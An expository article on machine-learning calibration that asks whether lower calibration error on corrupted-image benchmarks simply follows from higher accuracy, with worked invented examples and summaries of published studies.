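# Whether calibration gains on corrupted images merely follow accuracy gains

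## What are accuracy and calibration, and what would it mean for one to follow the other?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly. Its calibration is how closely its confidence, the probability it attaches to each answer, matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual illustration, in which a well-calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and about 80 are right. Calibration matters when people act on the confidence. A hospital might send low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor for review. If the software is 95% confident in answers that are right only 75% of the time, many of its mistakes never reach the doctor.

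Accuracy and calibration both tend to get worse on blurred, noisy or fogged pictures, and some training methods partly recover both. In *AUGMIX*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced one such method, AugMix, and tested it on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over four network designs, the error rate fell from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5%, and a measure of calibration error fell from 23.0% to 8.5%. They presented these as two improvements, one in robustness and one in uncertainty estimates. But if a classifier's confidence is far above its accuracy, any rise in accuracy narrows the gap, even when confidence doesn't change. AugMix's lower calibration error might therefore be a result of its higher accuracy rather than a separate improvement.

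### Corrupted test sets

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test sets. It applies 15 algorithms to the validation images of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, to imitate common problems with cameras, weather and image files. For example, Gaussian noise imitates low light, motion blur a moving camera, frost ice crystals on the lens, and JPEG artefacts heavy compression. Each corruption has five severities, giving 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, together called ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same method to the CIFAR test images. The corruptions don't change what an image shows, so the original labels still apply, and accuracy and calibration can be computed as they are on clean images.

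Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles damage that was absent from its training images. This limits which alterations can be used in data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images so that similar alterations affect it less later. AugMix applies three random chains of operations such as rotation to each training image, blends the results with the original, and penalises the network for predicting differently on the original and the altered copies. To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues left out brightness, contrast and several other operations that overlap with the benchmark, along with all noise and blur.

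Two details of the benchmarks can complicate comparisons between accuracy and calibration. First, a severity level is an algorithm setting, so level 3 may not do equal harm across corruptions. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found the original CIFAR settings inconsistent and published a refined set. Second, papers on ImageNet-C often report "mean corruption error", which divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early network from 2012. AugMix's score of 68.4% on that scale therefore does not mean that it mislabels 68.4% of the images. Comparing accuracy with confidence requires the plain error rate.

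### Measuring calibration

A neural network classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that largest probability is the confidence.

Nobody can check a single 80% prediction, which is simply right or wrong. So researchers sort the predictions by confidence, cut them into groups called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Let bin $m$ hold $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}_m$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the difference, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

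$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the differences before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr)^2}$$

Here is an invented classifier tested on 1,000 corrupted images.

| Bin | Predictions | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
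|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 110 | 50% | 55% | −5 points |
| Middle | 300 | 180 | 70% | 60% | +10 points |
| High | 500 | 375 | 95% | 75% | +20 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 14 points. The RMS calibration error is the square root of 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 400, or about 15.3 points. It is higher because squaring gives extra weight to the 20-point miss in the top bin. On the same bins, the RMS error can never be lower than the ECE, so an RMS value in one paper is not directly comparable with an ECE value in another. The choice of bins also varies between papers and can bias the estimate. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions in each bin.

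### Which way the confidence errs

Both formulas omit the direction of the error, which the signed confidence gap includes. This gap is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test set, so it is positive when a classifier is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. The invented classifier has a mean confidence of 78.5% and an accuracy of 66.5%, which gives a gap of +12 points.

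The gap of 12 is smaller than the ECE of 14 because the low bin is underconfident while the others are overconfident. The overconfident bins contribute 13 points to the ECE and the underconfident one contributes 1. The ECE adds these amounts, while the signed gap subtracts the second from the first. *V-ECE* (2026) makes the same split between overconfident and underconfident parts for problems with two classes. The ECE is therefore never smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel, a small gap alone is weak evidence of good calibration. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a practical guide from 2026, gives an example in which one group of items contributes 5.7 points to a pooled gap of 2.7, and other items partly offset it.

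Neural networks are often criticized as overconfident. On clean CIFAR-100 images, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small, older network, with a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence had risen more than its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports the less familiar problem of underconfidence in several newer vision models. If accuracy rises while confidence stays the same, an overconfident classifier moves closer to calibration, while an underconfident one moves further away.

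### Changing confidence and nothing else

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. It divides all the logits by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. For example, with three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary softmax gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. With $T = 2$, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 51%, 31% and 19%.

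Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it cannot change accuracy. It divides every logit by the same positive number, which leaves the largest logit largest, and the softmax preserves the order. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove the stronger result that temperature scaling is the only adjustment linear in the logits that never changes a prediction.

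To choose the temperature, practitioners usually take labelled images that the network has not trained on and minimise the cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a low probability on the true class. Mattei and Loureiro describe another option, which is to pick the temperature at which mean confidence equals accuracy, so that the signed gap is zero. The source of the labelled images matters a great deal in the study of corruptions. A deployed system could use a temperature fitted on clean images. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) fitted theirs this way in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, using 20% of the ImageNet validation images and keeping corrupted copies of those images out of the test. An oracle temperature, fitted on labelled corrupted images, is useful only for diagnosis, because a deployed system has no labels for the corrupted images it will encounter.

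For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any of the model's answers. Calibration can therefore change without a change in accuracy, at least on clean images. This result doesn't show what happened in any particular case where both changed.

### Three readings of "merely follows"

Accuracy and calibration, as defined, need not move together. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier that always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated but useless. For example, a program that ignores the picture and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% is right 10% of the time at 10% confidence. Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) describes a test on text in which a different way of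 computing a model's predictions raised accuracy on one dataset by 9.2 points but also raised the ECE from 4.6% to 12.4%.

The claim that a calibration gain merely follows an accuracy gain can mean at least three different things, and people conflate them.

To test the accounting reading, we can hold every confidence fixed, change some wrong answers to right ones, and recompute the calibration error. If the error falls as much as it did under the new training method, the accuracy gain accounts for the whole fall. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that when the more accurate of two language models has the lower calibration error, it may be better calibrated or may just make fewer mistakes. In their simplest case, every prediction has the same confidence $q$. With accuracy $a$, the ECE is $|a - q|$. For an overconfident model this is $q - a$,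 which drops by one point for each point of accuracy gained. When they compared models on matched sets of right and wrong answers, many apparent calibration advantages shrank and some rankings reversed.

On the predictive reading, calibration follows accuracy if a model's accuracy predicts its calibration. One can test this by plotting calibration error against accuracy for many models and fitting a trend. If a model trained with the new method falls on the trend, its calibration is no better than its accuracy predicts. If it falls below, the distance is its calibration residual, and that part of the gain needs another explanation. Minderer and colleagues did this kind of subtraction for two related scores. The weakness of this reading is that the trend depends on which models are included. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) found that, on clean CIFAR-10, more accurate networks were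 better calibrated among those above 90% accuracy, but it found no such pattern across its whole collection. For medical models that combine images and text, *MVC-Bench* (2026) reports correlations between accuracy and ECE that change sign with the calibration method and the underlying network.

On the causal reading, calibration "merely follows" accuracy if a new method would not improve calibration when accuracy was held fixed. Published tables rarely include that experiment, but Hu and colleagues unintentionally come close to it. They added a penalty on steep changes in the training loss to NoisyMix, an augmentation method that blends training examples and injects noise. On CIFAR-10-C, the ECE fell from 20.76% to 7.77% while accuracy changed by a quarter of a point. The causal version of "merely follows" is hard to defend for that penalty. The result does not carry over to augmentation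 methods that raise accuracy by ten or fifteen points, because there the method's own effect on calibration is mixed with the effect of higher accuracy.

An invented example shows how much the readings can differ. Every classifier in it is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals the signed gap.

| Classifier | Accuracy on corrupted images | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, standard training | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
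| Small network, new augmentation | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Large network, standard training | 70% | 88% | 18 points |

The augmentation raises accuracy by 10 points, leaves mean confidence unchanged, and lowers the ECE by 10 points. On the accounting reading, the accuracy gain fully explains the lower ECE. The large network is just as accurate as the augmented one, but under standard training its extra accuracy came with extra confidence, and most of the overconfidence remained. If other standard networks follow the same pattern, a forecast from accuracy would have put the augmented network's ECE at 18, which is 8 points too high, so the predictive reading fails. The causal reading probably fails too, unless the large network's size inflates its confidence independently of its accuracy. The augmentation may itself have kept confidence steady while accuracy rose, which the accounting reading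 assumes without explaining.

Conversely, accuracy can predict an improvement in calibration without causing any of it. In a hypothetical survey of twenty networks, ten have standard training, an accuracy of 60% and an ECE of 20 points, while the other ten have some other augmentation, an accuracy of 70% and an ECE of 4 points. A line fitted to these results predicts the ECE of the next augmented network perfectly. The accounting reading fails, however, because a 10-point gain in accuracy cannot lower ECE by 16 points at fixed confidence. Suppose also that when the augmented networks' training is cut short until their accuracy falls back to 60%, their mean confidence falls with it, from 74% to 64%. Their ECE is still 4 points, so the improvement in calibration did not depend on their higher accuracy.

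## Why can higher accuracy lower calibration error with no change in confidence?

Suppose a classifier labels a blurred photograph of a dog "cat" at 80% confidence. A wrong answer scores 0, so confidence minus correctness is 0.8 for this image. After better training, the classifier answers "dog", still at 80%. A right answer scores 1, so the difference is now 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. It has fallen by 1, as it would at any other unchanged confidence. On a test set of 1,000 images, ten such corrections raise accuracy by one point and lower the signed confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) by one point, although no confidence has changed.

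Whether the ECE drops as well depends on where the corrections fall.

### From the signed gap to the ECE

Write $g_m = \mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m$ for the difference in bin $m$, and $G$ for the signed gap over the whole test set. Averaging the bins by size gives back overall mean confidence minus overall accuracy, so $G$ is the same however one draws the bins. The ECE averages the sizes of the same differences:

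$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|g_m| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,g_m\Bigr| = |G|$$

Differences of opposite sign can cancel on the right side but not on the left, so the two sides are equal only when the differences in all bins have the same sign. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) treats the comparison of overall confidence with overall accuracy as an ECE with a single bin.

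The exact difference between the two quantities is easy to find. Let $O$ be the contribution of the overconfident bins to the ECE and $U$ the contribution of the underconfident ones. Then $\mathrm{ECE} = O + U$ and $G = O - U$, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = G + 2U$$

The invented classifier with three bins shows why $U$ matters. Its high bin is overconfident by 20 points and its low bin is underconfident by 5. We can compare correcting 50 mistakes in the high bin with correcting 50 in the low bin, leaving every confidence unchanged.

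| Invented classifier | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66.5% | +12 points | 14 points |
| 50 corrections in the high bin | 71.5% | +7 points | 9 points |
| 50 corrections in the low bin | 71.5% | +7 points | 19 points |

Accuracy rises by five points in both cases, and the signed gap falls by five. But the low bin was already underconfident, and the corrections raise its accuracy from 55% to 80% while its confidence stays at 50%, so the ECE goes up. An accuracy gain lowers the ECE point for point only when the corrected answers are in overconfident bins that stay overconfident.

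### Splitting a change in ECE

For a classifier that is overconfident in every bin, both before and after a change in training, $U$ is zero throughout. The ECE then equals the signed gap, and its change splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ECE} = \Delta(\text{mean confidence}) - \Delta(\text{accuracy})$$

If a classifier is underconfident in every bin, the signs on the right reverse. In each of the four invented cases below, the classifier is either overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin.

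| Invented case | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises, confidence stays fixed | 65% → 75% | 85% → 85% | 20 → 10 | −10 points |
| Accuracy and confidence both rise | 65% → 75% | 85% → 91% | 20 → 16 | −4 points |
| Confidence falls, accuracy stays fixed | 65% → 65% | 85% → 75% | 20 → 10 | −10 points |
| Underconfident classifier gains accuracy | 80% → 85% | 74% → 74% | 6 → 11 | +5 points |

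A ten-point drop in ECE can come from higher accuracy or just from lower confidence, and ECE values alone don't show which. If a paper also reports accuracy, and the classifier is overconfident in every bin, adding the ECE to the accuracy gives the mean confidence.

In practice a gain in accuracy tends to bring some confidence with it, because networks are usually more confident when they are right. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, split the signed gap in a way that makes this visible. Let $e$ be the error rate, $c_w$ the mean confidence on wrong answers and $c_r$ the mean confidence on right ones. Mean confidence is $e\,c_w + (1-e)\,c_r$, and subtracting the accuracy, $1-e$, leaves

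$$G = e\,c_w - (1-e)(1-c_r)$$

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy equals the error rate times the average confidence in wrong answers, minus the accuracy times the average doubt (100% minus confidence) in right ones. Suppose a hypothetical network has a 40% error rate and is 70% confident on average when wrong and 90% when right. Its gap is 0.4 × 70 − 0.6 × 10 = 22 points. If the error rate halves and the two averages stay the same, the gap is 0.2 × 70 − 0.8 × 10 = 6 points. Accuracy has risen by 20 points but the gap has fallen by only 16, because a larger share of answers is now in the higher-confidence group, which raises mean confidence from 82% to 86%.

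"No change in confidence" can mean two things. If every image keeps its old confidence, each point of accuracy gained removes a full point of overconfidence. If the network stays as confident as before both when it is right and when it is wrong, each point gained removes only 0.8 points in this example. The second meaning seems to me to better describe a network that has simply improved at its task, though it is an assumption about what training does.

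Confidence can also rise faster than accuracy. Wenger and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured its test error and ECE after every pass through the training data. The test error kept falling, but the ECE began to rise after 20 passes.

The underconfident case also matters in practice, because *Beyond Overconfidence* reports that several recent vision models are underconfident on clean images. An overconfident classifier can also become underconfident if its accuracy rises enough. The classifier at 65% accuracy and 85% confidence would be ten points underconfident if it reached 95% accuracy with its confidence unchanged.

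A similar pattern can appear across the classes of a single network. *The Bayesian Confidence (BACON) Estimator for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares each class's calibration error with the network's accuracy on that class. With ordinary softmax confidence, calibration error fell roughly in a straight line as class accuracy rose, as expected if confidence varies less than accuracy from class to class. With the paper's own estimator, which computes confidence differently, the relationship largely disappeared, apart from an uptick in calibration error at the highest accuracies. The link in that experiment therefore depended on how confidence was computed from the network's outputs.

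### The error rate as a ceiling

Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so in any bin, confidence minus accuracy is at most 100% minus accuracy, which is the bin's error rate. Adding up the overconfident bins shows that mean overconfidence is at most the overall error rate ($O \le e$). If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is also at most its error rate. The two are equal only if the classifier is 100% confident in every prediction.

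A large enough accuracy gain must therefore lower the ECE of such a classifier. Suppose the classifier starts with a 35% error rate and an ECE of 20 points, and new training cuts the error rate to 10%. If it is still overconfident in every bin, its ECE is now at most 10 points, even if its confidence has risen to 100% on every image.

It would be odd to conclude that that classifier had become better at detecting its own mistakes. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a uniformly confident predictor can have a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. One can instead measure ECE as a share of the maximum possible overconfidence. In the invented case where accuracy and confidence both rose, the ECE fell from 20 to 16 points, but the maximum fell from 35 to 25, so the share rose from 57% to 64%.

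The error rate is a ceiling on ECE only when the classifier is overconfident. A classifier that is right 95% of the time at a constant 60% confidence is underconfident, and it has an ECE of 35 points with an error rate of only 5%.

The error rate also doesn't limit the RMS calibration error, even for an overconfident classifier. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions. It has 100% confidence in 900 of them and gets them all right. It has 95% confidence in the other 100 but gets only 50 right. Its ECE is 0.1 × 45 = 4.5 points, just under its error rate of 5%. Its RMS calibration error is the square root of 0.1 × 45², or about 14.2 points, nearly three times the error rate.

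Published calibration errors that exceed the error rate are therefore not mistakes. In the AugMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that a Wide ResNet with standard training had an error rate of 5.2% and an RMS calibration error of 6.8% on clean CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 26.9% and the RMS calibration error was 27.6%.

The RMS calibration error has a weaker ceiling. In an overconfident bin, the squared difference between confidence and accuracy is at most the square of the bin's error rate, which is no larger than the error rate because the rate lies between 0 and 1. So if every bin is overconfident, the RMS calibration error is at most $\sqrt{e}$. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the ECE ceiling from 20 to 10 points, but lowers the RMS ceiling only from about 45 to about 32. The ceiling alone can therefore explain less of an improvement in RMS calibration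 error, which the AugMix paper reports.

### The calibration generalization gap

The arithmetic fixes what follows once confidence is known, but it doesn't explain why a trained network ends up with the confidence it has. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, approached that question by comparing a network's calibration on its training images with its calibration on new ones. They began with an inequality:

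$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|$$

They called the last term the calibration generalization gap. The inequality holds for any two numbers, so their argument depends on two claims based on experiments. First, networks trained with cross-entropy usually have a training ECE close to zero. Second, the calibration generalization gap is usually no larger than the error generalization gap, the difference between test error and training error. Together, these claims imply that a network whose test error is close to its training error will also be well calibrated on test images.

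Carrell and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They used only the car and truck classes, without data augmentation. Some networks trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, enough to memorise them, while others received fresh images on every pass. The group tested several architectures, including ResNets, Vision Transformers and older convolutional networks, and repeated the experiments with all ten classes.

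As one Vision Transformer trained, its calibration on test images worsened while its accuracy improved. Early on, test error was above 20%, but expected calibration error (ECE) was below 5 points on both training and test images. Test error then kept falling while test ECE rose. By the end, training error and training ECE were both near zero, and test ECE was close to test error.

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by becoming more confident, so continued training pushes confidence towards its ceiling of 100%. If the same happens on test images, the network makes every mistake with full confidence, and its ECE equals its error rate. Carrell and colleagues noted that, for networks large enough to fit their training data, test ECE converges to test error as training continues indefinitely. In that limit, the accounting version of "merely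 follows" is exactly right, since lowering error by one point lowers ECE by one point.

Away from the limit, the relationship between accuracy and calibration depended on the training regime. When Carrell and colleagues trained networks on sets of 500 to 10,000 images, which the networks memorised, final test ECE rose almost linearly with final test error. For a network that received fresh images and so couldn't memorise them, ECE stayed at about 5 points or less over a wide range of test errors, which made accuracy a poor guide to calibration.

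The claim about the two gaps adds little to the arithmetic once the network has fully memorised its training set. Training error and training ECE are then both near zero, so the claim reduces to test ECE being no larger than test error. Any classifier that is overconfident in every bin satisfies this automatically. The claim is more informative earlier in training, when the network still makes many mistakes on its training images.

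Carrell and colleagues suggested that heavy augmentation improves calibration by narrowing the difference between training and test error, which lowers the limit on test ECE. This is plausible, but it is not quite the claim that calibration follows accuracy. If two networks both have a test error of 20%, but one has a training error of zero and the other 12%, then under the two claims the limit on test ECE is about 20 points for the first and about 8 for the second. Augmentation that made the training images harder to fit could therefore lower the limit without correcting any test answers. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee a lower ECE, because the ECE may already have been well below the old limit.

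The experiments did not test the suggestion. Carrell and colleagues used no augmentation, and their test images came from the same source as their training images, with no blur, noise or other corruption added. The limit may also be too loose to explain much on a corrupted test set. For example, it would be 50 points for a network with no training errors and a 50% error rate on noisy images.

In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) offered a reason for the low training ECE. They proved that, in problems with two classes, a badly calibrated predictor could noticeably lower its loss through a simple adjustment of its output probabilities. A deep network can represent such an adjustment with a few extra layers, so thorough training should already have found it, though they presented this last step as a heuristic. The argument applies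 to training loss. Older image classifiers memorised small datasets, so low training loss did not ensure low test loss, and their calibration on new images suffered.

*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) tracked a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 under several training algorithms. Training ECE rose partway through training before falling again, so we can't assume it is zero throughout. With the Muon algorithm, it fell to near zero while test ECE stayed high. When squared error replaced cross-entropy, training ECE levelled off at a high value, so the claim about training calibration depends on the loss.

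The calibration gap may not always grow with longer training either. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) reports experiments with a two-layer network on a toy dataset, using a bin-free relative of the ECE. The calibration gap shrank as the training set grew, but it did not clearly widen with longer training, even though the cross-entropy gap did.

### A classifier that guesses

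A classifier can be well calibrated without being accurate. A program that ignores its images and gives each of ten classes a probability of about 10% has an ECE close to zero, even though its 90% error rate would allow up to 90 points of overconfidence. Hendrycks and colleagues used a random classifier of this kind to explain why calibration error is separate from classification error.

A classifier can be well calibrated at any higher accuracy too. *JUCAL* (2026) describes replacing the confidence of every prediction with the classifier's overall accuracy while leaving the predicted classes alone. For the three-bin classifier, this sets every confidence to 66.5% and lowers the ECE from 14 points to zero. The new confidences are useless for deciding which images a person should check, because they are all the same. Setting every confidence to 100% instead would raise the ECE to 33.5 points,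 which is the error rate. Varying the constant from 66.5% to 100% would produce every ECE from zero to 33.5 points.

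## Do more accurate models stay better calibrated on corrupted images?

The view that accuracy and calibration improve together on corrupted images owes much to two large comparisons, from 2019 and 2021. The first mostly varied the method and kept the network design fixed, while the second varied the design.

### Corruption worsens both measures

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested both on 16 types of corruption at five intensities. They compared standard training with several methods for producing more reliable confidence, including temperature scaling fitted on clean images, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the predictions from many passes over the same image. Their deep ensembles averaged the predictions of ten copies of the network, each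 trained from a different random starting point.

Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method as the corruption intensified. Ensembles were the most accurate on corrupted images and had the lowest ECE at the higher intensities. The table gives the ECE in points across the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
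|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Clean-fitted temperature | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The ensembles' advantage is largest on the hardest test sets. On CIFAR-10, dropout has a slightly lower median than the ensemble, and both dropout and temperature scaling beat the ensemble at the lower quartile.

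Accuracy doesn't explain the whole ranking. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class a model predicts, so the first two rows have the same accuracy, and the drop from 10.2 to 7.2 points on ImageNet comes entirely from changes in confidence. Dropout more than halved the median ECE on ImageNet, so its confidence was closer to its accuracy, but its predictions were slightly worse overall, with a Brier score of 0.754 against 0.733 for standard training. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, and it depends on both calibration and how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

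Ovadia and colleagues also checked whether ensembles did well just because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in the single networks on CIFAR-10. At medium and high corruption intensities, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

The finding that both measures worsen as a single network is tested on increasingly damaged images doesn't tell us whether a more accurate network would be better calibrated on the same images. Ovadia and colleagues found that better accuracy and calibration on clean images did not usually lead to better calibration on shifted ones. On MNIST, for example, stochastic variational inference, a Bayesian method, had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test digits but the best Brier scores on heavily shifted ones.

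### Larger networks under corruption

Minderer and colleagues compared families of networks, each consisting of similar designs in several sizes. They released measurements for 180 models from 16 families on 79 test sets, including the 75 in ImageNet-C. Their paper focuses on 28 models from eight families. One family, BiT, consists of ResNets pretrained on large labelled collections. Another, ResNeXt-WSL, was trained using the hashtags on billions of social media images. Two newer families, Vision Transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, don't use the convolutional filters found in ResNets.

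The group measured each model's ECE on ImageNet-C before and after applying a temperature fitted on clean images. In both cases, classification error and ECE generally rose together as the corruption became more severe, and ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families.

The temperature mattered for one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was underconfident on clean images. Corruption lowered these models' accuracy toward their confidence, so their ECE could fall as the images got worse. This happened only because the models started out underconfident, not because they were robust to corruption. Once a temperature fitted on clean images had corrected the underconfidence, their ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other models.

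Minderer and colleagues suspected that the underconfidence came from label smoothing, which trains a network on softened targets, such as 90% for the true class instead of 100%. To test its effect, they trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, networks with some smoothing had the lowest ECE on ImageNet-C, and the best amount depended on the corruption severity. After temperature scaling fitted on clean images, networks without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

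On clean images, the larger models in most families were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, which agrees with the earlier finding of Guo and colleagues. At high corruption severities, however, the larger models in most families were both more accurate and better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling. Their error and ECE also tended to rise more slowly as the images got worse. These results are better evidence of a link between accuracy and calibration than the severity trend is, because they compare different networks on the same corrupted images.

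Minderer and colleagues also reported a strong correlation between error and ECE within every family. But each point in that analysis was one model on one test set, so the correlation mixes differences between models with differences between mild and severe corruption. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, warn that pooling easy and hard datasets can create an apparent trend that is absent within each dataset.

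| Invented network | Severity | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Mild | 20% | 4 points |
| Large | Mild | 15% | 5 points |
| Small | Severe | 60% | 14 points |
| Large | Severe | 55% | 15 points |

At each severity, the large network is more accurate but worse calibrated than the small one. ECE still rises steeply with error in a line fitted to all four points, because severe corruption raises both. Someone using this pooled correlation to choose between the two networks would wrongly expect the large one to be better calibrated.

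The size comparison at high severities suggests that pooling doesn't fully explain the correlation between error and ECE in the real models. But the correlation doesn't mean that one causes the other. Minderer and colleagues expected some correlation because random noise in a model's outputs would raise both its error and its calibration error. A training method that made the outputs less noisy could then improve both accuracy and calibration, without the accuracy gain causing the calibration gain.

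### Equal accuracy, different calibration

If accuracy alone determined calibration, two models with the same error rate on the same images would have the same ECE. The families in Minderer and colleagues' study did not behave like that. For each family, they fitted a curve to the results on ImageNet-C after temperature scaling:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = a \cdot e^{\,k}$$

Here $e$ is the error rate, and $a$ and $k$ are constants fitted for each model family. The fitted values are $a = 0.09$ and $k = 0.98$ for ViT, and $a = 0.19$ and $k = 1.03$ for ResNeXt-WSL. At an error rate of 40%, the curves give an ECE of about 3.7 points for ViT and 7.4 for ResNeXt-WSL.

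Because both exponents are close to 1, ECE is roughly a fixed share of the error rate, about 9% for ViT and 19% for ResNeXt-WSL. If corruption lowered accuracy but not confidence, an overconfident model's ECE would rise point for point with its error rate. If the ViT models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence must have fallen by about 0.9 points for each point of accuracy lost. The link between ECE and error rate therefore depends heavily on how closely a family's confidence falls with its accuracy.

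On clean images, too, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models of the same accuracy. Varying a BiT model's size changed its accuracy and ECE but didn't remove this difference.

Minderer and colleagues tested whether the amount of pretraining data could explain the difference. They compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data consistently raised accuracy on clean ImageNet, especially for the larger models, but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE at the three data sizes was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points for a small BiT model, and 2.72, 3.11 and 2.36 points for a larger one.

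When the group pretrained one of the larger BiT models for about ten times as many steps, the model's error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6%, but its calibration got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 1.9 to 2.8 points. Pretraining on more data also made BiT models more accurate, but it left their calibration about the same.

These two experiments are strong evidence that not every accuracy gain improves calibration, but they are weaker evidence about corrupted images. Neither tested its models on ImageNet-C, where there was much more miscalibration to remove. On clean images, the ECE after temperature scaling was only two or three points, which left little room for improvement, and whether ECE rose or fell with accuracy among BiT models depended on the number of bins.

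### Choosing between accuracy and calibration

When one model is more accurate and another is better calibrated, which should a user choose? Minderer and colleagues studied a case in which the user can decline to rely on a prediction, as when a clinic sends an uncertain scan to a doctor. Suppose declining costs 1 unit and a wrong answer costs $c$ units. If the user declines a share $r$ of the images, those with the lowest confidence, and the model's error rate on the rest is $e_r$, the average cost per image is

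$$r + c\,(1 - r)\,e_r$$

On clean ImageNet, the larger of two BiT models had an error rate about 8 points lower than the smaller one, but an ECE 0.9 points higher. The larger model incurred a lower total penalty at every penalty level tested, as long as the user declined no more than about 70% of the images. Comparisons within other families gave similar results on clean ImageNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. A ResNeXt-WSL model with an error rate 3 points lower than a ViT model's and an ECE 3 points higher also incurred a lower penalty in most settings.

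The test favours accuracy by design, though. When two models decline the same share of images, the result depends only on how many accepted predictions are wrong, which depends on how each model ranks its predictions and not on its calibration. Multiplying every confidence by 0.9 would change the ECE but not the ranking, so the result would stay the same. Calibration matters more when the user accepts predictions based on their stated probability, for example all those above 95%.

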